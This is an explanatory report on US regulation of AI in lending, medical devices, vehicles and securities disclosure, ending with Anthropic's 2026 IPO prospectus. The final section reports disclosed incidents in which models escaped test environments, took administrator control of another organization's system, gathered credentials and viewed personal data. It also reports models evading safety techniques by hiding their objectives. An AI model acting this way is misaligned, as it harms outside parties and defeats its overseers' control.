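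The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) replaced the effects test with a statement that ECOA does not recognize it. The bureau deleted a comment about algorithms warning that neutral factors in a credit scoring system could still be challenged because of their effects. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted lending programs for disadvantaged groups.

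Supporters of the rule told the bureau that disparate impact discourages lenders from trying new models, including ones that might approve more people, because they can't be sure how each group will fare. Opponents said AI makes the doctrine more necessary, since a lender can discriminate through a model without intending to. Both claims are plausible, because a rule that makes lenders check their models for unequal effects will catch some bad models and delay some good ones. But the bureau said policy "cannot override the law" and based its decision mainly on what Congress wrote in the 1970s.

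### What did Congress mean by "discriminate"?

The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. It has decided the question for several similar laws, and much of the argument is about how closely ECOA's wording matches theirs.

| Law | Key words | Does it allow disparate impact claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, on employment | "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee | Yes (1971) |
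| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Nearly the same words | Yes (2005) |
| Fair Housing Act, on sales and rentals | "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home | Yes (2015) |
| Fair Housing Act, on home loans and similar transactions | "discriminate against any person" because of race and other traits | Yes (2015) |
| ECOA | "discriminate against any applicant" on the basis of race and other traits | Undecided |

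In the 2015 case *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that a discrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and covering it fits the law's purpose. The CFPB relied on the phrases in the first three rows, which refer to consequences, and found nothing like them in ECOA. It added that the Federal Reserve had relied on congressional reports rather than the words of the statute when it wrote the original effects test in 1977.

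The provision in the fourth row is a problem for the bureau because it is worded much like ECOA, yet the Court held that it allows disparate impact claims. The bureau replied that the Court had explained this part of its decision only briefly. It also pointed to an exemption in the same section of the Fair Housing Act that lets property appraisers consider factors other than race. Appraisers would need that exemption only if using neutral factors could otherwise break the law, which suggests that Congress had disparate impact in mind. ECOA's exemptions are different. One lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system, which would otherwise be intentional discrimination.

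The bureau's answer is careful, though it conceded in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after the original law. Opponents of the rule also found some support in ECOA's text, which requires a court setting punitive damages to consider how far a lender's violation "was intentional." That phrase seems to imply that some violations are unintentional. The bureau answered that it may refer only to degrees of intent, from recklessness to malice.

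The history of the law favors the opponents more clearly. In 1976 a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies could look at "the effects of a creditor's practices" and named *Griggs* as a guide. Congress reenacted the whole statute that year with the committee's report in front of it, which weakens the reply from the rule's supporters that the committee was writing two years after Congress had chosen the word "discriminate." Congress also rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. The bureau counted two federal appeals courts that had found that ECOA allows disparate impact claims and two more that had assumed it, and it could not cite one that had ruled the other way.

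So the outcome depends a good deal on how much weight judges give to history when the text gives little guidance. The current Supreme Court tends to give history little weight. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog, expects the question to reach the justices and says they may well side with the bureau.

Two lawsuits are under way. In May 2026 the National Fair Housing Alliance, another nonprofit and two consulting firms sued in Washington, D.C. One of the firms, SolasAI, sells software for finding less discriminatory versions of models, so the rule directly threatens its business. The plaintiffs say the bureau misread the statute and violated rulemaking procedures. They also argue the rule is invalid because of how the bureau's acting director got his job, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). They did not ask the judge to suspend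 the rule in the meantime, and written arguments are scheduled through January 12, 2027.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Boston on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

If the plaintiffs win, lenders may still escape liability for what they did while the rule was in force. ECOA protects a lender that followed an official regulation in good faith, even if a court later strikes the regulation down. A lender that stopped testing its models in July 2026 could try to rely on that protection, although it might still be liable under other laws.

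### What a rejected applicant can still use

The ban on intentional discrimination still stands, and it covers more than explicit rules like iTutorGroup's. A lender that deliberately uses zip codes as a stand-in for race is discriminating intentionally, as several supporters of the CFPB's rule said in their comments. But intent is hard to prove, and there may be none if a model picked up the stand-in without anyone noticing. A company that tests its model, finds the problem and keeps using the model anyway is in a weaker legal position, which gives less scrupulous companies a reason not to test.

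Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims against employers under Title VII and against mortgage lenders under the Fair Housing Act. The change to Regulation B matters most for credit cards, car loans, personal loans and some small business lending, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). Even for these types of credit, people can sue under ECOA and ask a judge to reject the bureau's interpretation, since courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

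States have their own discrimination laws, which the federal rule doesn't change. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites New Jersey's disparate impact rules and a Massachusetts settlement over AI in student lending. California has amended its employment regulations to expressly cover automated hiring tools, and its supreme court held in 2023 that some of an employer's agents can be directly liable under state law.

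Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Campbell used nearly all the legal tools in this area in her case against the lender Earnest, which she settled in July 2025. Earnest's underwriting model used the average rate at which borrowers from an applicant's college had defaulted on their loans. Campbell alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. A college's default rate shows why disparate impact matters for algorithms. The rate contains no information about an applicant's race and may help to predict repayment, and a lender could use it without wishing to discriminate, but the lender would be judging applicants partly by what other people from their college did.

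Campbell also alleged that Earnest automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status, and that its notices to rejected applicants did not always give accurate reasons. Earnest denied the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million, stop using the default rates, and set up a system for testing its models and correcting unfair results.

Campbell announced the settlement less than three months after the president ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate impact. A national lender might well apply such changes everywhere, because running a separate model for one state is inconvenient. But a borrower with another lender in another state can't count on the attorney general there to bring a similar case.

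## When can safety regulators clear or recall AI software?

Earnest didn't need permission to start judging borrowers by their colleges, and Massachusetts acted only after the model was in use. Companies that make medical devices and cars face closer supervision because their products can kill people. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to authorize many medical devices before they go on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars in advance, but it can make companies recall any that turn out to be dangerous.

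### What makes software a medical device

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device partly by its purpose, which lawyers call its intended use. The definition covers machines, "contrivances" and similar articles intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect how the body works. (Products that work mainly through chemical action are usually drugs instead.) The FDA determines intended use mainly from what the maker claims in labels, advertisements and sales talks, and sometimes from the product's design. A magnifying glass for stamp collectors isn't a device, but the same glass becomes one if its maker sells it to doctors for examining skin.

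When Congress set up the current system for regulating medical devices in 1976, it was thinking mostly of physical objects such as pacemakers. Software first came under the system as a part of machines. Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave six patients massive overdoses, partly because of software errors. The FDA drafted its first software policy in 1987, and came to treat a program with a medical purpose as a device even if it ran on an ordinary computer.

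Congress effectively accepted that reading in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which took some kinds of software out of the definition. There would have been no need to exclude them if software could not be a device. The Act excluded software for hospital administration, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle, for keeping patient records, and for storing or displaying test results. It also excluded some software that helps doctors make decisions, if it meets four conditions:

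- It doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's history or published guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

The last condition may be hard for a neural network to meet, for much the same reason that lenders struggle to explain credit denials. A doctor who sees only "82% risk of sepsis" can't check how the software arrived at that figure. A language model can add a fluent explanation, but the explanation may not match how the model reached its answer.

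### One chatbot, sold in two ways

Suppose a developer sells the same chatbot on two websites, marketing it on one as a general assistant that drafts emails and answers questions, and on the other as a diagnostic aid that "tells you whether your chest pain is a heart attack." A user who describes chest pain would get the same answer from both.

The diagnostic aid is clearly a device, because its maker says it diagnoses a disease. The exclusion for decision support doesn't apply, because the advice goes to patients. The exclusion for healthy lifestyles doesn't apply either. Selling the product without FDA authorization would be illegal even if all its answers were right.

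The general assistant is much harder to call a device. Its developer surely knows that some people will ask it about chest pain, just as they look up symptoms in search engines and encyclopedias, but doesn't offer it for that purpose. The answer could change if the developer ran advertisements about customers who had used it to diagnose themselves. A "not medical advice" line in the terms of service probably wouldn't outweigh those advertisements. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that even low-risk software can come under FDA oversight if its claims or functions suggest clinical decision-making. When OpenAI launched a health section of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the section was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

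The developer could also sell the chatbot to doctors as a tool that suggests possible diagnoses and cites its sources. That version might qualify for the 2016 exclusion, but not if it also interpreted heart traces.

The law classifies general assistants and diagnostic aids by what their makers promise, which is only loosely related to how much harm they can do. A general assistant may give medical answers to far more people than a diagnostic aid would.

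### Three routes to market

Some of the simplest devices need no review. Companies can take the rest through three main review routes, and AI devices have gone through all three.

| Route | When a company uses it | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | The new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective; any new technology raises no different questions of safety |
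| De Novo | The device is new but its risk is low or moderate | Its benefits outweigh its risks, and rules for that type of device can keep it reasonably safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | The risk is high, or the other routes don't fit | Its own scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, gives reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |

In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease in people with diabetes, through the De Novo route. Unusually, no doctor had to interpret the image. The company tested the software on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It correctly identified about 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and about 90% of those who did not. Makers of similar software could then use the 510(k) route and compare their products with IDx-DR.

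The great majority of AI devices have gone through 510(k), which often requires no new clinical trial. A company may be able to test its software on stored scans instead, which is much cheaper but can't show how doctors will use the software or whether patients will do better. Over time, new devices can also become less like the ones that were originally tested, because each may be cleared by comparison with a predecessor that was cleared the same way.

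The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its September 4, 2026, update, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The list had 1,451 a year earlier. None of the devices uses generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA cautions that the list is not exhaustive.

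### Updating a model within agreed limits

A company normally needs a new FDA review before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI developers, who may want to retrain a model every few months. In 2019 the FDA suggested reviewing planned changes in advance, but noted that it might need more authority from Congress. Congress granted that authority in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Act. The FDA says the section covers every type of device, not just those that use AI.

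The company writes what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan. For software that flags possible bleeding in brain scans, the process might go like this (the numbers are invented):

1. The company lists the changes it wants to make. It plans to retrain the model on new scans and to support one more brand of scanner.
2. It writes a protocol for making them, which covers where the new scans will come from, how it will retrain the model, and what test each new version must pass. Here, the model must catch at least 92% of bleeds and correctly clear at least 90% of the scans without one.
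3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. It submits the plan along with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews them together.
5. After authorization, it retrains the model and runs the test. If the new version passes, the company can update the labeling and release it without asking the FDA again.

Suppose a new version catches 95% of bleeds but correctly clears only 88% of the other scans. Some hospitals might prefer it, but the company can't release it under the plan. A change that fails the plan's criteria or isn't in the plan needs a new submission, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. The company would also need a new submission if it wanted the software to look for tumors.

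If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing the test by luck, and the company tries ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, assuming the results are independent. A good protocol therefore limits how often the company can try again, or requires fresh scans.

The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and published a new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. A new commissioner could withdraw the guidance but could not remove the power in section 515C. The plans suit a model that does one measurable job, but a developer would find it much harder to list in advance the changes in the next version of a general-purpose chatbot.

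### Looser guidance and therapy chatbots

On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised two guidance documents, one on decision support software and one on wellness products. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that neither document specifically mentions AI. They also found it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without asking for public comment.

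Under its previous guidance, the FDA generally expected exempt decision support software to offer doctors a list of options. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that makes a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The wellness guidance gives similar freedom to some wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, if their makers sell them for general wellness and not for managing a disease. Six months earlier, the FDA had sent the fitness band maker Whoop a warning letter over its blood pressure feature.

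The next day the FDA withdrew a 2017 document on how to evaluate medical software clinically, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). These changes did not alter the statute, and a later commissioner could reverse them.

The FDA has been slower to decide what to do about generative AI. It convened its outside advisers on digital health to discuss the subject in November 2024, and again a year later to discuss its use in mental health. At the second meeting, they considered a hypothetical chatbot that treats adults with depression. Such a product is hard to test because it can say almost anything, and a rare bad answer to a suicidal user matters more than thousands of good ones. A trial that shows an average improvement in patients' moods could easily miss those rare answers.

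A company can probably avoid FDA review by selling a similar chatbot as a companion or wellness app and not claiming that it treats depression. Woebot, a company that offered a therapy chatbot with mostly scripted answers, closed its app in 2025, and its founder partly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorization. If careful companies leave the market and users move to untested companions, strict review of the few products that claim to treat illness may not make people safer. The FTC's study of companion chatbots covers some products the FDA doesn't review, but the FTC can't require companies to prove that a chatbot is safe before they release it.

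### Driving software as a safety defect

US carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards mostly cover equipment, such as brakes and mirrors, and include no general test of how well software drives.

Tesla relied on this system for its Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified the car, and began commercial service in Austin on September 3, 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, according to its notice on *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). NHTSA is asking what data Tesla relied on and how far it had simply decided that some standards don't apply to such a car, whereas the FDA would have asked its questions before the first sale.

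NHTSA has shown little interest in moving toward the FDA's approach. In 2026 it withdrew a proposed program for evaluating automated vehicles, according to Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and even that program would have been voluntary.

NHTSA has no standard for driving software, so it relies on the law about defects. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to report it to NHTSA, notify the owners and fix it for free. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 covers "motor vehicle equipment" as well as whole cars, and NHTSA counts driving software as equipment. A defect can be in how a vehicle performs, so the agency doesn't have to find a faulty line of code.

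A federal appeals court helped NHTSA in 1975 by holding that a vehicle can be defective even if it fails because of misuse, as long as the misuse is reasonably foreseeable. The case involved truck wheels that broke when owners overloaded their trucks. The same reasoning suits driver-assistance software that still needs the driver to watch the road. If the manufacturer should have expected drivers to look away, it can't simply blame them for doing so.

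NHTSA usually starts with a preliminary evaluation and may then move to a more thorough engineering analysis. Most recalls are formally voluntary. If a company refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, but it may then have to prove the defect in court. NHTSA also drops cases. In April 2026 it ended an investigation into a Tesla feature for moving a car remotely because the incidents had been infrequent and minor and Tesla had updated the software, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

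### Did the Autopilot recall work?

Tesla's Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a distance from the car in front, while the driver is supposed to supervise. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021 and eventually reviewed 956 crashes. In *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency set aside about half of them, for instance because it had too little data or another vehicle was at fault. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

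- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes to which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently contributed. It concluded that the system gave drivers a lot of confidence but did too little to keep them attentive.

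After two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States. Tesla sent the fix over the internet, so owners didn't have to take their cars in. The update enlarged the warnings on some models and checked drivers' attention more strictly just after they turned on Autopilot and near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings would lose Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added an optional setting that turns off cruise control when a driver accidentally cancels the automatic steering, so that the car slows down noticeably.

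When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the fix worked. It explained its doubts in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). It had already identified 20 crashes in cars with the new software, including some from each of the three groups. When its testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began. The optional setting was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while driving. NHTSA also asked why Tesla had released other safety updates outside the recall.

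The 20 crashes show that the fix didn't prevent every accident, but it may have prevented some. To measure its effect, NHTSA would have to compare crashes per mile before and after the fix, and it asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without it. That comparison could still mislead, because Tesla made other changes at about the same time. The investigation appears to still be open.

By January 2026 Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Recalls that require a visit to a garage rarely reach that share. But the figure doesn't measure whether drivers now pay more attention.

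Waymo's robotaxis had a similar problem, but without a driver who could be at fault. Some of them stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing. When Waymo filed a recall in December 2025, it had already updated every affected vehicle, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). More incidents occurred in Austin the following month. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating them, but it can only make recommendations. In November 2026 NHTSA opened its own investigation of the fix. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

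Regulators need evidence from the road after a software recall as well as before it, because the fix may change how a system behaves in most situations but not all. When a recall replaces a faulty airbag, engineers can test the new part directly.

### The order to report crashes

NHTSA gets much of that evidence from an order it issued in June 2021. The order required 108 companies to report crashes in which automated driving or certain driver assistance systems were on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. NHTSA could issue it without a new law because the 1966 Act, as amended, lets the agency require "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions."

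Before then, carmakers mostly had to report deaths and injuries only when someone blamed a defect, and only every three months. Their reports didn't show whether the car had been driving itself.

The order has changed twice in substance:

| Version | Most serious crashes | Less serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Report within one day, update on the tenth | Monthly, for fully automated systems only |
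| 2023 | One day for deaths, hospital treatment, or crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists; five days for others, such as those that set off an airbag | Monthly, for fully automated systems only |
| 2025 | Five days for all of these | Monthly, for fully automated systems only, and generally not for minor damage if another vehicle hit the automated one |

"Fully automated" here includes systems that may ask a driver to take over. Since 2025, companies also don't have to report a crash with driver assistance if the only serious consequence was that a vehicle needed a tow. In *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), NHTSA defended the longer deadline on the grounds that the one-day deadline had forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA itself often took several days to follow up. The agency expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year from about 110 companies.

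Most commenters on the order in 2026 wanted NHTSA to keep it, though many wanted changes. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the agency refused to drop driver assistance systems from the order, but also refused to make companies report near misses. It plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would make the duty to report more durable, since the current version expires in April 2028 and NHTSA has been able to amend it without a full rulemaking.

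The reports have led to investigations. In October 2024, four of them prompted NHTSA to examine Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a more advanced system than Autopilot that still requires supervision. All four crashes happened when glare, fog or dust reduced visibility. By March 2026 the agency had found nine such incidents, one of them fatal, and it escalated to an engineering analysis covering more than two million cars (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). Tesla estimated that an update it had developed might have made a difference in three of the nine.

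The same investigation exposed a weakness in NHTSA's oversight, which depends heavily on companies noticing crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes in which the system was on, and NHTSA thinks Tesla may have reported too few crashes as a result. Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened, which isn't necessarily a violation because the deadline runs from when the company learns of a crash.

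Outsiders see even less than NHTSA does, because a company can ask the agency to keep three things confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. Researchers would probably want these details most. Hill and Parkinson (2026) raised this problem in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, their report on the latest filings. The totals are also a poor way to compare companies, because they don't account for how many miles each company's cars drive, and some cars automatically send their makers more data than others.

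### What other regulators lack

The FDA's main advantage is that the company has to produce the evidence. If nobody knows whether a diagnostic program works, its maker can't sell it. In an unfairness case, the FTC has to show that harm was likely. NHTSA is closer to the FTC, because a carmaker can put new driving software on the road and the agency then has to find a defect.

NHTSA learns about accidents without waiting for a victim to complain. Device makers likewise must tell the FDA when their products may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Lenders and employers have no general duty to tell a federal agency that their models have treated people wrongly. AI laboratories have newer duties to report incidents, which come from other laws.

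Regulators can penalize companies for incomplete reports. In 2024 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, agreed to pay $1.5 million because its first reports on a crash omitted that its car had dragged a pedestrian. The maximum penalty is now $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations, according to NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

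Both agencies also employ people who can check what a company tells them. NHTSA has its own test center, where staff tried out the Autopilot fix, and the FDA has reviewers who can question how a company chose its test data. An agency staffed mainly by lawyers would have to hire experts or take the company's word. This advantage is fragile, since both agencies lost staff in the 2025 federal cuts.

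A recall also covers products that people already own, whereas many FTC orders mainly restrict what a company may do or say from then on. In principle, recalls would suit AI models that people use over the internet, because the developer can replace the model on its own servers without anyone's help. But the FDA and NHTSA can act only if the model is part of a medical device or a vehicle, and most uses of general-purpose models involve neither.

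## What must companies tell investors about AI?

Securities law applies to any company that raises money from investors, so it covers developers of general-purpose models that the FDA and NHTSA can't regulate. A company must not mislead the people who buy its shares, and if it sells shares to the public, it must also describe its main risks. Securities law doesn't require the company's products to be safe.

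### Who owes what to investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and private investors both sue under Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The rule bans materially false or misleading statements in connection with buying or selling securities. It covers a startup's pitch to venture capitalists as well as a listed company's annual report. The SEC or the investor must show that the speaker lied or was reckless. The SEC can also sue under parts of the Securities Act of 1933 that require it to show only carelessness.

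The Supreme Court held in 2024 that investors can sue a company under Rule 10b-5 over a half-truth, but not for merely failing to mention something. A company that sells shares to the public must disclose more, because it has to file a registration statement that discusses what makes the investment risky. If that document contains a material falsehood or leaves out something required, buyers can sue under Section 11 of the 1933 Act without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. An honest mistake is no defense for the company, but its directors and the banks that run the sale can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to ask hard questions beforehand.

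Investment advisers have additional duties to their clients. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 requires them to act in their clients' interests and disclose conflicts of interest, and the SEC's marketing rule requires them to be able to back up factual claims in advertisements.

These duties can extend to how an adviser looks after its models. Employees of the hedge fund manager Two Sigma knew by 2019 that staff could alter its trading models without approval, but the firm didn't fix the problem until 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorized changes that cost some funds $165 million. Two Sigma repaid the funds and in January 2025 agreed to a $90 million penalty. The SEC could bring this case about model security only because the firm's own clients were at risk.

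### Material to whom?

A false statement is illegal under these laws only if it is material. The Supreme Court said in 1976 that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the "total mix" of information. For an event that may never happen, courts consider both how likely it is and how much it would matter to the company.

How much a risk matters to investors can be very different from how much it matters to the public. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs society $1 trillion. The expected cost to society is $10 billion. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion. If courts would make the company pay only $5 billion, because the cause is hard to prove, the expected loss falls to $50 million. That is 0.05% of the company's value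 and 0.5% of the expected cost to society.

The SEC's staff warn against treating materiality as a purely numerical test. Most investors would want to know about a 1% chance of losing everything, but a 1% chance of losing $5 billion is much less certain to be material. A disappointing sales quarter is often material even if it harms nobody outside the company.

### Claiming AI that wasn't there

The SEC's cases about AI washing, meaning false or exaggerated claims about a company's use of AI, have mostly involved simple facts.

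| Company | Claim | What the SEC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia (2024) | Its AI used clients' own data to pick investments | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions (2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and offered AI-driven forecasts | It couldn't support the first claim, and the second was false | $175,000 penalty |
| Presto Automation (2025) | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | Most orders needed human workers; the first version it deployed belonged to another company | Order to stop; no penalty |
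| Nate (2025) | Its app used AI to complete online purchases | Overseas contractors did the work by hand | SEC lawsuit and criminal charges against the founder |

Delphia and Global Predictions were investment advisers, so the SEC could rely on the stricter rules for advisers. Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it wasn't using client data in this way, but it kept making the claim until 2023. Presto was a listed company that sold technology to restaurants. The SEC charged it over its public filings and statements, but imposed no penalty after considering its cooperation and poor finances.

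A company's claims about AI can lead to a securities fraud case even if the company isn't listed and has never filed anything with the SEC, as the case against Albert Saniger shows. He raised more than $42 million from investors for his private startup, Nate, and prosecutors alleged that the share of purchases its software completed by itself was effectively zero.

The SEC filed the Nate case in April 2025, under the new administration. Two months earlier, it had set up a unit whose priorities include fraud involving AI. As in the FTC's deception cases, the standard was what the company itself had said.

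### The rule the SEC dropped

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that went further. It would have required brokers and investment advisers that used predictive technology in dealing with investors to check whether the technology took the firm's own interests into account. If it put those interests ahead of investors', the firm would have had to remove the conflict or neutralize its effects.

A brokerage app might use a model to decide which alerts to send, and train it to maximize the firm's revenue. The model might learn that certain customers trade more after a late-night alert about a falling stock. The firm would have told these customers nothing false. It may owe them a duty under existing rules if an alert counts as a recommendation, but many alerts probably don't. Under the proposal, even if the firm had told customers about the conflict, it would still have had to find out what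 the model was doing and correct it, perhaps by retraining it without revenue as a goal.

The industry objected most strongly to that last feature, since securities rules often let firms handle conflicts by disclosing them. Firms also complained that the proposal duplicated their existing duties and defined technology broadly enough to include a spreadsheet. They were right about the definition, which covered almost any method of predicting or guiding investors' behavior. Their case for disclosure was weaker, because a sentence in the terms of service does little to protect customers from a model that has learned to exploit their habits.

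The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said it would issue a new one if it returned to the subject. It can still sue the brokerage for lying about its model. If the brokerage says nothing untrue, the SEC has to apply duties written for human brokers and advisers to the model's behavior.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed its registration statement on October 26, 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the statement's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's equivalent filing. The following month, Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

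Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Some of the more specific warnings concern internal deployment, which most older laws barely cover. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes the company as saying that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Anthropic warned that models behaving in unintended ways could undermine that research or introduce flaws into future models. It added that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure whether they are behaving as intended "may decline."

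Anthropic also described past incidents in which four of its models got out of their test environments and into real computer systems, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*). An error in cybersecurity testing with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. One model found a stored password, took administrator control of another organization's system, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and had found no evidence that the models were trying to evade oversight.

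Almazora also reports that Anthropic delayed training its next frontier base model for more than a month while it improved its protections against theft. Anthropic told investors about the delay partly because similar pauses could reduce its revenue. Outsiders interested in safety can learn of the delay from the same disclosure, though they would want to know about it for almost the opposite reason.

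A week later Anthropic added a warning about its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it plans to take as its models become more capable. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company said it might "imminently" reach the policy's threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. Crossing it would trigger extra safety rules.

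### What Anthropic could be liable for

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that no regulator, including the SEC, has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Enforcement comes later, mostly from investors.

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). If it had misdescribed its safety testing and the price fell to $50 when the truth came out, a buyer in the offering who then sold could claim up to $33 a share under Section 11. Anthropic could reduce that amount by showing that some or all of the fall had another cause. Someone who paid $97.17 at the end of the first day's trading could also claim up to $33, because the law counts only losses below the offering price. With 980 million shares sold, the total could exceed $30 billion, far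 more than the FTC's maximum penalty for violating an order.

Anthropic's predictions in an initial public offering have less legal protection than they would in a later report. In 1995, Congress gave listed companies a safe harbor for forward-looking statements that come with proper warnings, but excluded initial public offerings. Courts may still find that a clear warning kept a prediction from being misleading.

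A warning can mislead investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook already knew what Cambridge Analytica had done when it told investors that others might misuse its users' data. It paid the SEC $100 million in 2019. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers California let investors sue over the same kind of warning, and the Supreme Court later dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding it. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, would have taken much the same risk if it had warned only that its models "could" break into other people's systems. For the same reason, once it has reached its scaling threshold, it can't safely keep saying that it may soon do so.

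Anthropic's safety commitments are harder to sue over. In its *voluntary commitments*, Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary, and it keeps the policy separate from the framework it uses to comply with SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. Securities law doesn't make a voluntary policy binding, so Anthropic can rewrite it as long as it doesn't mislead investors about the change. It would risk liability if it told investors it had run the policy's tests when it hadn't. Courts usually dismiss general statements, such as a commitment to responsible development, as too vague for anyone to rely on.

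The closest precedent may be the SEC's case against Boeing. After the first fatal crash of a 737 MAX in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies," even though an internal review had already found that its flight control software posed a continuing safety issue. The SEC treated the assurance as misleading to investors, and Boeing paid $200 million in 2022. An AI company that publicly called a model safe after its own tests had found a serious problem could face a similar case.

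Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic played down the danger in its prospectus. He complains that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most problems with controlling its models as ordinary ones. An investor would struggle to win a case on those grounds, since the prospectus includes the words "catastrophic or existential". The investor would have a stronger case if Anthropic had left out a specific test result that it knew about and that contradicted something it said.

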